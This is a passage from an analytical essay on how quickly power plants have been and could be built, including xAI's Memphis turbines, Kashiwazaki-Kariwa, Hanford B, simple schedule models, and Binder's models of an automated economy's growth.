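Antares signed a multi-year fuel agreement in October and is taking its first electricity-producing reactor through the Department of Energy's review (Patel, 2026, *Antares Secures BWXT Fuel Agreement, Advances DOE Review for Electricity-Producing Mark-1*). The company plans to use the same building and fuel as before. Aalo and the data centre company Crusoe plan a joint demonstration in 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Aalo, Crusoe Plan 2027 INL Demonstration*). Deployable planned further physics tests for the rest of 2026.

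All of them still need an NRC licence before they can sell power commercially. Aalo hopes to have more than a gigawatt running by the end of 2030, which would take about a hundred of its 10-megawatt reactors. Its speed so far is weak evidence that it can meet that target, because it has not yet built the parts of the plant that carry heat.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI got hundreds of megawatts running at about the speed at which the start-ups reached a few watts. In June 2024 it announced a data centre in an empty appliance factory in Memphis, and it says it built the first phase in 122 days. Because the grid connection was small at first, the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. By late August the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, had counted at least 18. Its aerial photographs from the following spring showed 35.

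xAI used existing trailer-mounted turbines, so it didn't have to wait for a manufacturer to build new ones. These turbines need a gas line, cables and firm ground, but no boiler, steam turbine or cooling tower.

xAI also started the turbines without air permits. The company and the county health department said the turbines were temporary equipment and therefore exempt for up to a year. The law centre replied that federal law had no such exemption for turbines of this size, and in June 2025 the civil rights group NAACP announced that it would sue. The next month the county issued a permit for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts.

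xAI then did much the same a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, where it bought the site of a former power plant in 2025. State regulators let trailer-mounted turbines run for up to a year without a permit. In spring 2026 they approved 41 permanent turbines, and the NAACP sued over those that had been running unpermitted.

Much of the time xAI saved came from generating power before the dispute over permits was settled, since permitting a large gas plant can easily take a year. The turbines exposed neighbours to nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. Although xAI develops AI, there is no sign that AI planned the installation.

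### A battery and a solar farm built in months

Batteries and solar farms are permanent plants that can be built almost as quickly. In March 2017, after blackouts in South Australia, Elon Musk offered to install a 100-megawatt battery within 100 days of signing a contract, or provide it free. The state chose his company, Tesla, in July. The 100 days began at the end of September, and the Hornsdale battery opened on 1 December, about two months later.

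However, Tesla had already installed about half of the battery when the 100 days began. The project took 147 days from when the state chose Tesla to the opening. That was still very fast, and it depended on factory-made battery units and a site beside a wind farm that already had a grid connection. The battery cost about 90 million Australian dollars. It could deliver full power for only a little over an hour, and it stores electricity but doesn't generate it.

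The Kamuthi solar farm in southern India is closer to what a large AI project would need. The Indian company Adani says it built the 648-megawatt farm in eight months in 2015 and 2016, for about $680 million, with around 8,500 workers. That is an average of just under three megawatts a day. Press reports often say crews installed 11 megawatts a day, which must be a peak rate, because at that pace they would have finished in two months.

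Adani got this speed from an enormous workforce, and robots might replace some of it. The farm has about 2.5 million panels. In Australia, Luminous achieved a rate of 450 panels per robot per shift. At that rate, 37 robots could place all the panels in 150 working days, with two workers per robot plus technicians. Other crews would still have to build the foundations, lay the cables and connect the farm to the grid.

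### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 and 7

Units 6 and 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, on Japan's west coast, are the best evidence that builders can finish a large nuclear plant quickly. Each produces about 1,350 megawatts and took 48 months to go from first concrete to commercial operation. Work on Unit 6 ran from November 1992 to November 1996, and work on Unit 7 from July 1993 to July 1997. Unit 6 began sending power to the grid after 39 months.

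They were also the first two reactors of their type, the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. First-of-a-kind reactors usually run late, as Vogtle did, but General Electric, Hitachi and Toshiba had started developing this one in the late 1970s and had settled most of the details before construction. Planners used three-dimensional computer models to find clashes in the design. Some crews assembled large modules on the ground while others prepared the spots where these would go, and a very large crane then lifted the modules into place.

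The workforce had been building reactors almost continuously. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had opened two other reactors on the same site in 1990 and two more in 1993 and 1994. Supervisors and suppliers could move from one job to the next without the long gaps that American builders have had.

The whole project took much longer than four years. TEPCO decided to build the pair in about 1987, received the government's main permit in 1991, and started excavating later that year, so Unit 6 took around nine years from decision to commercial operation. An AI that only matched the Japanese builders' speed on site would leave more than half of that time unchanged. It might save more by finishing in one year a design that took these companies about ten, if the physical tests could be done that quickly.

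### Hanford B

The B Reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, is the most extreme case. It was the world's first large reactor, built to make plutonium for atomic bombs. The chemical company DuPont began construction in October 1943 and started the reactor less than twelve months later, on 26 September 1944. The first chain reaction in history had taken place in the Chicago pile less than two years earlier, in December 1942.

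The reactor was designed to produce 250 megawatts of heat, more than eight times what Aalo plans for its first power plant. It had no turbine and no containment building. Pumps pushed water from the Columbia River through the core, and the water sat briefly in holding basins before returning to the river. Engineers were still designing parts of the plant while crews built others.

The government spent more money and used more workers at Hanford than any company would have. The construction workforce for the whole site peaked at about 45,000, and the site had cost nearly $400 million by the end of 1946, roughly $6 billion to $7 billion today. Officials gave local residents as little as a month to leave their homes. There was no independent regulator, and cleaning up the site's radioactive waste has since cost far more than building the plant.

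Hanford also shows why a successful start-up at low power is limited evidence that a reactor will work at full power. Within hours of reaching higher power, the reactor began to shut itself down. Physicists worked out that the chain reaction was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, faster than the gas disappeared. The effect is negligible at a few watts, so a zero-power test would not have revealed it. DuPont's engineers had insisted on about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists' design had, and loading fuel into them solved the problem. Even so, the reactor didn't reach full power until February 1945.

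Reactor designers now know about xenon and can calculate its effect. But an AI planner told to finish as early as possible might well have removed those spare channels, which some people in 1943 thought were a waste of time and material.

### What made them fast, and what AI could add

The fast projects shared several causes, and AI could supply only some of them. Nearly all had an urgent reason to finish: a war, a presidential deadline, a blackout or a race to train AI models. Urgency made the owners willing to pay for night shifts, idle spares and equipment that might turn out to be useless. AI can't create that willingness by itself, although the companies building AI already have it.

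AI could probably help most with finishing designs early or keeping them simple. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had a mature design, Deployable chose one with easily available materials, and a solar farm repeats the same few parts. AI could help engineers finish drawings before construction. It could also identify which parts suppliers have in stock, so that engineers could design around those parts, much as Deployable's engineers did.

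Valar's factory and site crews could work at the same time because each knew what the other would deliver. If the reactor's dimensions had changed in January, crews in Utah might have had to break up fresh concrete. An AI that tracked how every task depended on the others could let a project overlap more of them with less risk of rework. A human manager would still have to accept some risk, since nobody can be sure what a regulator will object to.

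Having equipment and facilities already available mattered even more. xAI had turbines, Deployable had a shielded room, and Hornsdale had a grid connection. AI can search for such resources and match them to projects. It can't increase the supply, at least until it also speeds up factories, so a second company looking for an empty shielded room may not find one.

AI guidance could replace only part of the experience these projects relied on. Aalo trained former navy reactor operators, and the Japanese crews had just built similar plants. Deployable had 100 helpers from a national laboratory, which could hardly lend that many people to each of fifty small reactors at once.

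Relaxing rules is a political choice that doesn't require any advance in AI. The Department of Energy shortened its process, and Mississippi allowed turbines without permits. AI might let regulators finish a strict review quickly, which would be a better way to get the same speed. The department's 45-day reviews don't test this idea, because officials also changed the rules and the reactors were tiny.

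### How far to trust the fastest cases

All these projects are well known because they were fast, so they give a misleading picture of what a typical builder could achieve. Luck alone can produce an impressive record. Suppose 100 equally good teams each build the same plant, with an average time of 60 months and a standard deviation of 10. If the times follow a normal distribution, the fastest team will finish in about 35 months on average. Its next plant would most likely take about 60 months, but an observer who studied only that team would look for something it did to explain its speed.

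The test reactors have the same problem on a small scale. Only three of the 11 projects in the Reactor Pilot Program met the deadline (Deployable entered through the Launch Pad), and the department had selected those 11 from the companies that applied. Some of the others were harder projects, such as Oklo's 75-megawatt power plant, which is not due to operate until 2028. How long the successful projects took is therefore weak evidence of how long an average start-up would need.

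Two reactors in a row at Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant took 48 months each to build, and the country's median construction time stayed close to that for two decades. Luck is unlikely to explain a speed that several companies and thousands of workers repeated, so other builders with similar designs and experience could probably match it.

A single project can prove that a construction time is possible, which averages can't do. Unit 6 shows that concrete, steel and testing don't make a four-year reactor physically impossible. Hanford shows that people can build a large reactor core and its cooling system in under a year if they leave out the turbine and most of the protections that a modern regulator would demand. Each example is proof only for what was actually built, so it would be wrong to add a few months for a turbine hall to Hanford's eleven and conclude that a safe gigawatt power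 station would take fifteen.

Kashiwazaki-Kariwa's record of 48 months isn't a physical minimum, since its crews worked with the computers of the early 1990s and had no capable robots. But no power station of that size has been completed in one or two years, so a forecast that AI will build large reactors that quickly has to rest on an argument about which of the remaining tasks AI could shorten.

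## Models of how far schedules could shrink

Any estimate of the total time AI could save must combine known durations with assumed speed-ups. For a single plant, this is simple arithmetic. Researchers have also built larger models of how fast power plants and the factories that supply them could multiply if AI and robots did all the work.

### Adding up one project

If each stage has to finish before the next one starts, the new project time is the sum of what remains of each stage:

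$$T = \frac{t_1}{s_1} + \frac{t_2}{s_2} + \dots$$

Here *t* is the time a stage takes today and *s* is how many times faster AI makes it. As AI shortens the other stages, those it can't speed up soon take up most of the total time. If they make up a quarter of today's schedule, the project can be at most four times as fast, even if AI finishes everything else instantly.

For parallel branches, only the longest counts:

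$$T = \max(T_1, T_2, \dots)$$

A project that has to wait for several parallel branches usually takes longer than the average branch, because durations vary. Suppose a branch is equally likely to take 20 or 30 months, so it averages 25. With two such branches, the later one finishes after 27.5 months on average, because both take 20 months only a quarter of the time. With eight, the number of near-critical chains that the monitor listed at Vogtle 3, the average is almost 30 months. If an AI caught problems early, so that each branch was equally likely to take 22.5 or 27.5 months, the branches would still average 25 months, but the last of the eight would finish after about 27.5 months on average, two and a half months sooner.

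### Three kinds of plant at three levels of AI

The worked cases below start from these durations, in months.

| Plant | Paperwork | Longest equipment wait | Site work | Start-up tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas | 12 | 54 (turbine) | 18 before the turbine is needed, 15 after | 3 |
| Large reactor | 48 | 48 (pressure vessel) | 12 to prepare the site, 30 before the vessel is needed, 41 after | 13 |
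| Solar with batteries, on the grid | 30 | 33 (transformer) | 12 on the farm, alongside 23 on grid upgrades | 3 |
| Solar with batteries, off the grid | 12 | — | 12 | 3 |

Most of the totals come from evidence in earlier sections. The turbine wait is four and a half years, the midpoint of the four-to-five-year range, and the gas plant's 36 months of construction is the midpoint of the range for the Trumbull plant in Ohio. The reactor takes 84 months from first concrete, as Spangler and colleagues projected for the next American AP1000s. Its last 13 months match those of Vogtle 4. The grid-connected solar farm takes 56 months, the American median for large projects.

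The rest are assumptions, including the reactor's four years of design and licensing, the four-year wait for its vessel, the off-grid farm's year of permits, and the points at which crews need the main equipment. "Paperwork" means design, permits, reviews and grid studies. The developer orders equipment early enough to add no delay beyond the wait for delivery, and reactor crews can prepare the site while the paperwork continues.

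The next table gives the speed-ups, all of them assumptions.

| Kind of work | AI drafts documents | AI-directed human labour | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Instant | Instant | Instant |
| Site work | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Equipment wait | 1 | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| Start-up tests | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |

Assuming instant paperwork is far too generous, since regulators, neighbours and grid operators all take time, but it shows the most that AI could save there. The figure of 1.5 for site work is close to the ratio between the construction times of two Chinese reactors of the same design, which took 88 and 61 months. Robots could reach 3 just by working three shifts a day instead of one. The equipment figures are roughly what GE Vernova's queue would give if AI raised turbine output by 25% or 100% from 2028.

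These are the resulting project times, in months.

| Plant | No AI | AI drafts documents | AI-directed human labour | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas | 72 | 72 | 59 | 43 |
| Large reactor | 132 | 102 | 79 | 54 |
| Solar with batteries, on the grid | 56 | 36 | 31 | 24 |
| Solar with batteries, off the grid | 27 | 15 | 10 | 6 |

Completing paperwork instantly doesn't shorten the gas plant's schedule, because getting the turbine takes longer than the permits and early site work. It does cut a year from an 84-month schedule if a lender won't pay for the turbine until the permits arrive. It also saves a year if the developer has already bought a turbine that is ready to ship.

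Making the paperwork instant shortens the reactor's schedule by two and a half years, although the paperwork took four. The crews would be ready for the pressure vessel at month 42, but it arrives at month 48, and they still need a year to prepare the site. The grid-connected solar farm's schedule shortens by 20 months of a possible 30, because the transformer then takes longer than any other branch of the schedule.

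At full automation, waiting for equipment takes up 36 of the gas plant's 43 months and 22 of the grid-connected farm's 24. Doubling the robots' speed again would save the gas plant only two and a half months. But if there were no queue for turbines and the factory could make one in 6 months instead of 18, the plant would take 13 months.

The reactor result depends more on the figure for site work. The Idaho formula that Forsyth and colleagues used implies a speed-up of only about 1.18, even if labour productivity doubles. With 1.18 in place of 1.5, the reactor would take 87 months instead of 79 under AI-directed human labour.

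### What intelligence can't speed up

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discusses such limits more generally in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggests considering the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much a task gains from extra intelligence when its other inputs stay the same. Beyond some point, a smarter planner helps little because something else is holding up the work.

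Amodei lists several such limits, and most of them apply to power plants. Physical processes such as heating thick steel are slow, and some data, such as test results for a new fuel, are missing. People and laws also impose delays, and the laws of physics set the final limit.

Amodei expects powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He also expects AI to get around most of the limits on progress over time, but not the laws of physics.

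In the worked cases, a developer could avoid the wait for a transformer by building the solar farm off the grid. With full automation, that project takes 6 months instead of 24. How much AI shortens the time it takes to get power therefore depends partly on how freely the buyer can choose another kind of plant.

### Ten times the output from human workers

In the worked cases, the wait for equipment depends on other factories, so forecasters also need a model of the wider economy. Davidson and Hadshar's longer forecast begins with the tenfold gain that Forethought expects from AI-directed human labour. A forum version of the Forethought note adds that this gain could come within a few years.

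The estimate multiplies three effects of AI: it makes each manual worker about twice as productive, makes organisations about three times as productive, and frees enough office workers to double the manual workforce. The result is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, rounded to 10. The paper describes itself as a rough research note and its numbers as uncertain.

The evidence that individual workers could produce more comes from wages and output. American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and studies within firms find the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The wage range is weak evidence because it compares low-paid labourers with high-paid ones, rather than average workers with the best, and because pay also depends on region, unions and danger. The studies of output are better evidence, but if the best bricklayer is fast because of strength and years of practice, advice through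 a headset will close only part of the gap.

The factor of three for organisations is harder to defend. It comes from the difference between top firms and average ones. Damon Binder, a physicist and senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, examines similar data in Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). In American statistics, a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile of productivity gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes only about a third of the spread to things AI could plausibly supply, such as better management, research and worker education, and the rest to pricing, location and measurement error.

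A third of 50% is about 17%. For sectors outside manufacturing, including construction, he assumes a gain of just 10%. The two estimates don't measure quite the same thing, since output per worker varies more between firms than output per unit of all inputs. A firm can have high output per worker because it owns more machines.

Replacing 3 with 1.17 lowers the product from 12 to about 4.7. It falls further if the workers have to share the same machines. Doubling both the number of workers and their individual productivity quadruples effective labour, but in a standard textbook model where labour accounts for half of production costs, output rises only by the square root of four, or twofold. Multiplying that by 1.17 gives about 2.3.

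A factor of roughly two to five therefore seems easier to support than ten for the first few years. More machines would raise it, but they must be built first. AI might also find methods that no firm uses today, and data on existing firms can't rule that out.

Even a true tenfold rise in output might only mean ten times as many plants under construction at once, each taking as long as before.

### When robots build robots

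The second stage in the Forethought note is full automation, in which robots also make more robots. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the number of robots would then double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling.

The first model compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines. (The note gives these figures in billions, evidently by mistake.) If all of that output were new factories and machines, the total stock of them would double in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to one year.

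The other method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six labourers, each paid $40,000 a year, would earn back its price in five months. However, doubling the robot population that quickly would require building new factories in weeks, and they now take one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar expect rushing to be very expensive, so they lengthen the estimated doubling time to one to two years. They then shorten it to about one year because AI would also replace the paid office work that accounts for part of the robot's price.

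These methods support only a rough order-of-magnitude estimate. The note's main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but its appendix concludes that early doublings are likely to take "a few years". The difference matters a lot to a company planning its power supply, because the number of robots would grow 32-fold in five years with a one-year doubling time, but only about threefold with a three-year doubling time.

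### The fastest an automated economy could grow

In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder attempts a more detailed calculation of how fast the economy could copy itself. He assumes that AI and robots have already replaced every worker, that production methods otherwise stay the same, and that the economy reinvests everything it makes.

Suppose a workshop has machines worth $100 million and makes $80 million of goods a year. It uses $15 million of those goods as materials and $5 million to replace worn machines. If the remaining $60 million consists of exactly the machines it needs, the workshop can grow at a rate of 0.6 a year. With continuous compounding, it doubles in size in about 14 months.

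A real economy needs many goods in the right proportions. The US government publishes input-output tables that record what each industry buys from the others, and Binder combines the 2017 tables, which cover 398 sectors, with data on the equipment each sector owns. The fastest balanced growth satisfies

$$x = (A + D + gK)\,x$$

Here *x* lists the output of every sector, *A* gives the materials each sector uses per dollar of output, *D* gives the replacement of worn equipment, *K* gives the equipment and buildings each sector needs, and *g* is the growth rate. Solving the equation also gives the best mix of industries, in which construction and machinery make up more than a third of output, compared with less than 6% of the American economy today.

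At current working hours, including the cost of robots and computers, the economy would grow at a rate of 0.56 a year, doubling in about 15 months. If factories ran around the clock except for maintenance, the rate would be 0.79, and the economy would double in under 11 months. Binder then adds costlier mining, a more expensive energy supply and construction delays, which reduce the rate to 0.59. If people also consume a realistic share of the output, the rate falls to 0.32 and the economy doubles in 2.2 years.

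### What a construction lag costs

The delays in this model are construction lags, the average time that capital sits in an unfinished building or machine before it starts to produce. The lag is about half the construction time, because capital is added throughout construction. A factory that takes six months to build has a lag of about three months.

Lags cost more when growth is fast because the same steel could have been multiplying elsewhere. In the model, a dollar that waits for *L* years costs the economy as much as $e^{gL}$ dollars of capital that starts work at once. Structures make up about half of the capital in the fast-growing economy, so a simplified version with a two-year lag on structures is

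$$g\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{2g}\right) = 0.79$$

This gives a growth rate of about 0.45. Binder's full calculation, which treats materials and wear separately, gives 0.49. The two-year lag cuts growth from 0.79 to 0.49 and lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to 17.

Binder guesses that robot crews working around the clock could finish factory structures in three to six months, compared with one to two years for most factories now. His main evidence is that Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days to build. That shows six months was possible for one large factory, but three months is still a guess, and both figures are for factories, not power plants.

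In Binder's model of an automated economy, slow construction reduces growth but can't stop it. A lag of two years corresponds to four years of construction, about what Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 and 7 took. Even if every building in the economy took as long as these reactors, which are among the fastest large ones built, the economy would still double in a year and a half.

In Part 3, Binder reconsiders production methods that people chose when labour was expensive. Without office space for human staff, and with cheaper machines that wear out sooner, he estimates a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. Lags reduce growth more at these rates. In a simple model with a one-year lag on all capital, growth of 0.79 falls to about 0.49, while growth of 2 falls to about 0.85.

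These lags exclude all regulatory time and order backlogs, two of the largest delays in the worked cases. Binder leaves out backlogs because they measure the length of a queue rather than the time it takes to build something. That makes sense for an economy in which turbine factories have been growing in step with demand for years, but not for a developer who orders a turbine in 2027. In the fully automated gas case, the backlog lengthens the schedule from 13 months to 43.

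### Getting there from today's economy

The maximum growth rate applies only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services, and too little machinery, to grow that fast. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the shift from today's mix to the right one. The model starts on the day when AI can replace all workers and keeps people's consumption at its present level.

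Machinery and metal production double within months. Utilities, mainly electricity, grow the slowest of the important sectors because power plants need a lot of capital and the economy already devotes much of its capacity to them. With factories running around the clock, utility output doubles in 2.4 years if new plants work immediately, and in about four years with average lags of roughly four to six months.

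The second doubling is quicker than the first. In a version of the model where the economy reinvests half of its output and new capital takes half a year to come into use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes 2.3. Scrapping existing buildings for parts saves a few months at most, since most of them are homes or are still in use.

Making the robots is a small part of the problem. The model has about 20 million of them after four years, and Binder cites a study of component suppliers by the research group Epoch AI, which found that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030.

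This result is more useful for energy forecasts than the one-year doubling time. Even with free robot labour, full cooperation between industries and no permits, doubling the electricity supply would take years. One AI project could grow faster by outbidding other buyers, but if it kept doing so, it would soon crowd out its own suppliers, which also need electricity.

### A solar plant that copies itself

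Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* is about whether better technology could remove this limit. It uses energy payback time, the time a power source takes to produce as much energy as it took to make. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. That time sets a maximum growth rate for an economy that runs entirely on such panels, even if nothing else is scarce.

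Binder first applies the idea to existing technology. In an economy that has replaced fossil fuels with electricity from ordinary solar farms, power generation would be the slowest sector to reproduce itself, with a payback time of 1.6 years. The next slowest of the sectors he lists, machine tools, takes about a month. The economy would double in about 17 months, compared with about 7 if it kept burning fossil fuels. Better power plants could speed up growth only so much, because even with free energy the fossil-fuelled economy's growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year.

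The payback time is long partly because manufacturers build panels to survive 25 years outdoors. That suits a buyer who can borrow at 5% interest. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel's output soon becomes a tiny share of the total, so its later output hardly matters. Binder therefore designs a power system to last one year, using extremely thin solar cells in a sheet of plastic film, iron-air batteries for the night and aluminium power lines.

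With storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, the materials and assembly take about 10.4 days of the system's output to repay. The factories that make the parts also take energy to build, and this burden rises with the growth rate because a fast-growing economy has had less time to use each factory. The fastest possible growth rate per day satisfies

$$10.4\,g + 154\,g^2 = 1$$

The second term represents the factories. The solution is a growth rate of about 0.054 per day, which gives a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in building factories and processing materials lengthen the doubling time to 16 days.

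Binder presents this as what decades of engineering might allow, and he designed the system with help from an AI model. Manufacturers don't yet make the solar cells at large scale, and the battery catalyst has run for hundreds of hours rather than a year. The calculation also covers only energy, and Binder accepts that vehicles, robots and computer chips could be slower to multiply because they have longer supply chains. The design shows that a solar supply that doubles in weeks is physically possible, but it is far from ready to build.

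### Why Binder sets nuclear aside

At the limits of physics, a nuclear plant could also take days or weeks to generate the energy used to build it. Binder sets nuclear power aside because reactors are large individual facilities whose long construction times would slow growth.

Binder's earlier figures show how much the lag matters. He finds that, without any lags, an economy running on nuclear power at projected 2030 costs could grow at 0.50 a year, slightly faster than the 0.45 for solar with four hours of batteries. (Four hours of storage would not last the night, so the solar figure is probably too high.) But if a reactor takes five years to build, the average lag is two and a half years, and at that growth rate each dollar spent on it effectively costs $3.50. A solar farm that takes one year to build has an average lag of six months, which raises its effective cost by only about a quarter.

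This reasoning assumes that reactors are slow to build, which AI might change. If robots could build a reactor in a year, its lag would match the solar farm's. Small factory-built reactors might come closer to that than large ones. But in the worked case, a large reactor still takes four and a half years under full automation, partly because of the pressure vessel.

### Objections to the growth models

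Binder's results all depend on full automation, which doesn't exist. The economists Jones and Tonetti argue that growth speeds up remarkably slowly as machines take over more tasks. They attribute this to "weak links", slowly improving tasks that people still do and that other tasks can't easily replace, which limit output even when machines do most of the work.

Binder (2026) replies in a shorter article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, that people replaced by machines could move to the remaining tasks. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, and AI would probably have learned the last tasks by then.

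The disagreement is largely about how long AI would remain unable to do the last tasks. The argument that displaced workers could take on those tasks holds better for total output than for one plant's schedule. If only one licensed inspector may approve a weld, extra workers can't shorten the wait, at least until some of them qualify. If the remaining task is a 60-day test, adding people doesn't help.

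Vasco Grilo accepts that the calculations show such growth is possible but objects that they are very weak evidence of how likely it is (Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*). This seems right about the input-output model, which assumes automation and leaves out laws, wars and voters. In a separate argument that the growth is likely, Binder claims that slow adoption would only delay it, and that bans would fail because any state or country that allowed the robots would become much richer than its neighbours.

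That argument better supports the claim that growth will happen eventually than the claim that it will happen by a particular date. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when sufficiently capable AI will arrive, which could be 2030 or 2050. But a few years could be the whole period covered by a forecast of how far one AI project could pull ahead in the early 2030s.

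The averages in the model may also hide bottlenecks. A reader of Part 1 suggested that chip production would be the main obstacle because it is very complex and has long lead times. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by expanding production earlier. But he admitted that he hadn't investigated this in detail and that his model could hide a chip shortage within a larger sector.

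The same problem applies to gas turbines. The model of the transition has only 71 sectors, so it groups the few foundries that cast single-crystal blades with much more ordinary production. If the sector's output can double in months, the model assumes blade output can too, although the companies that make the blades are planning expansions that take years. A fast-growing economy could avoid this shortage by building solar farms instead. For gas plants in the next decade, the turbine makers' expansion plans are better evidence than the model.
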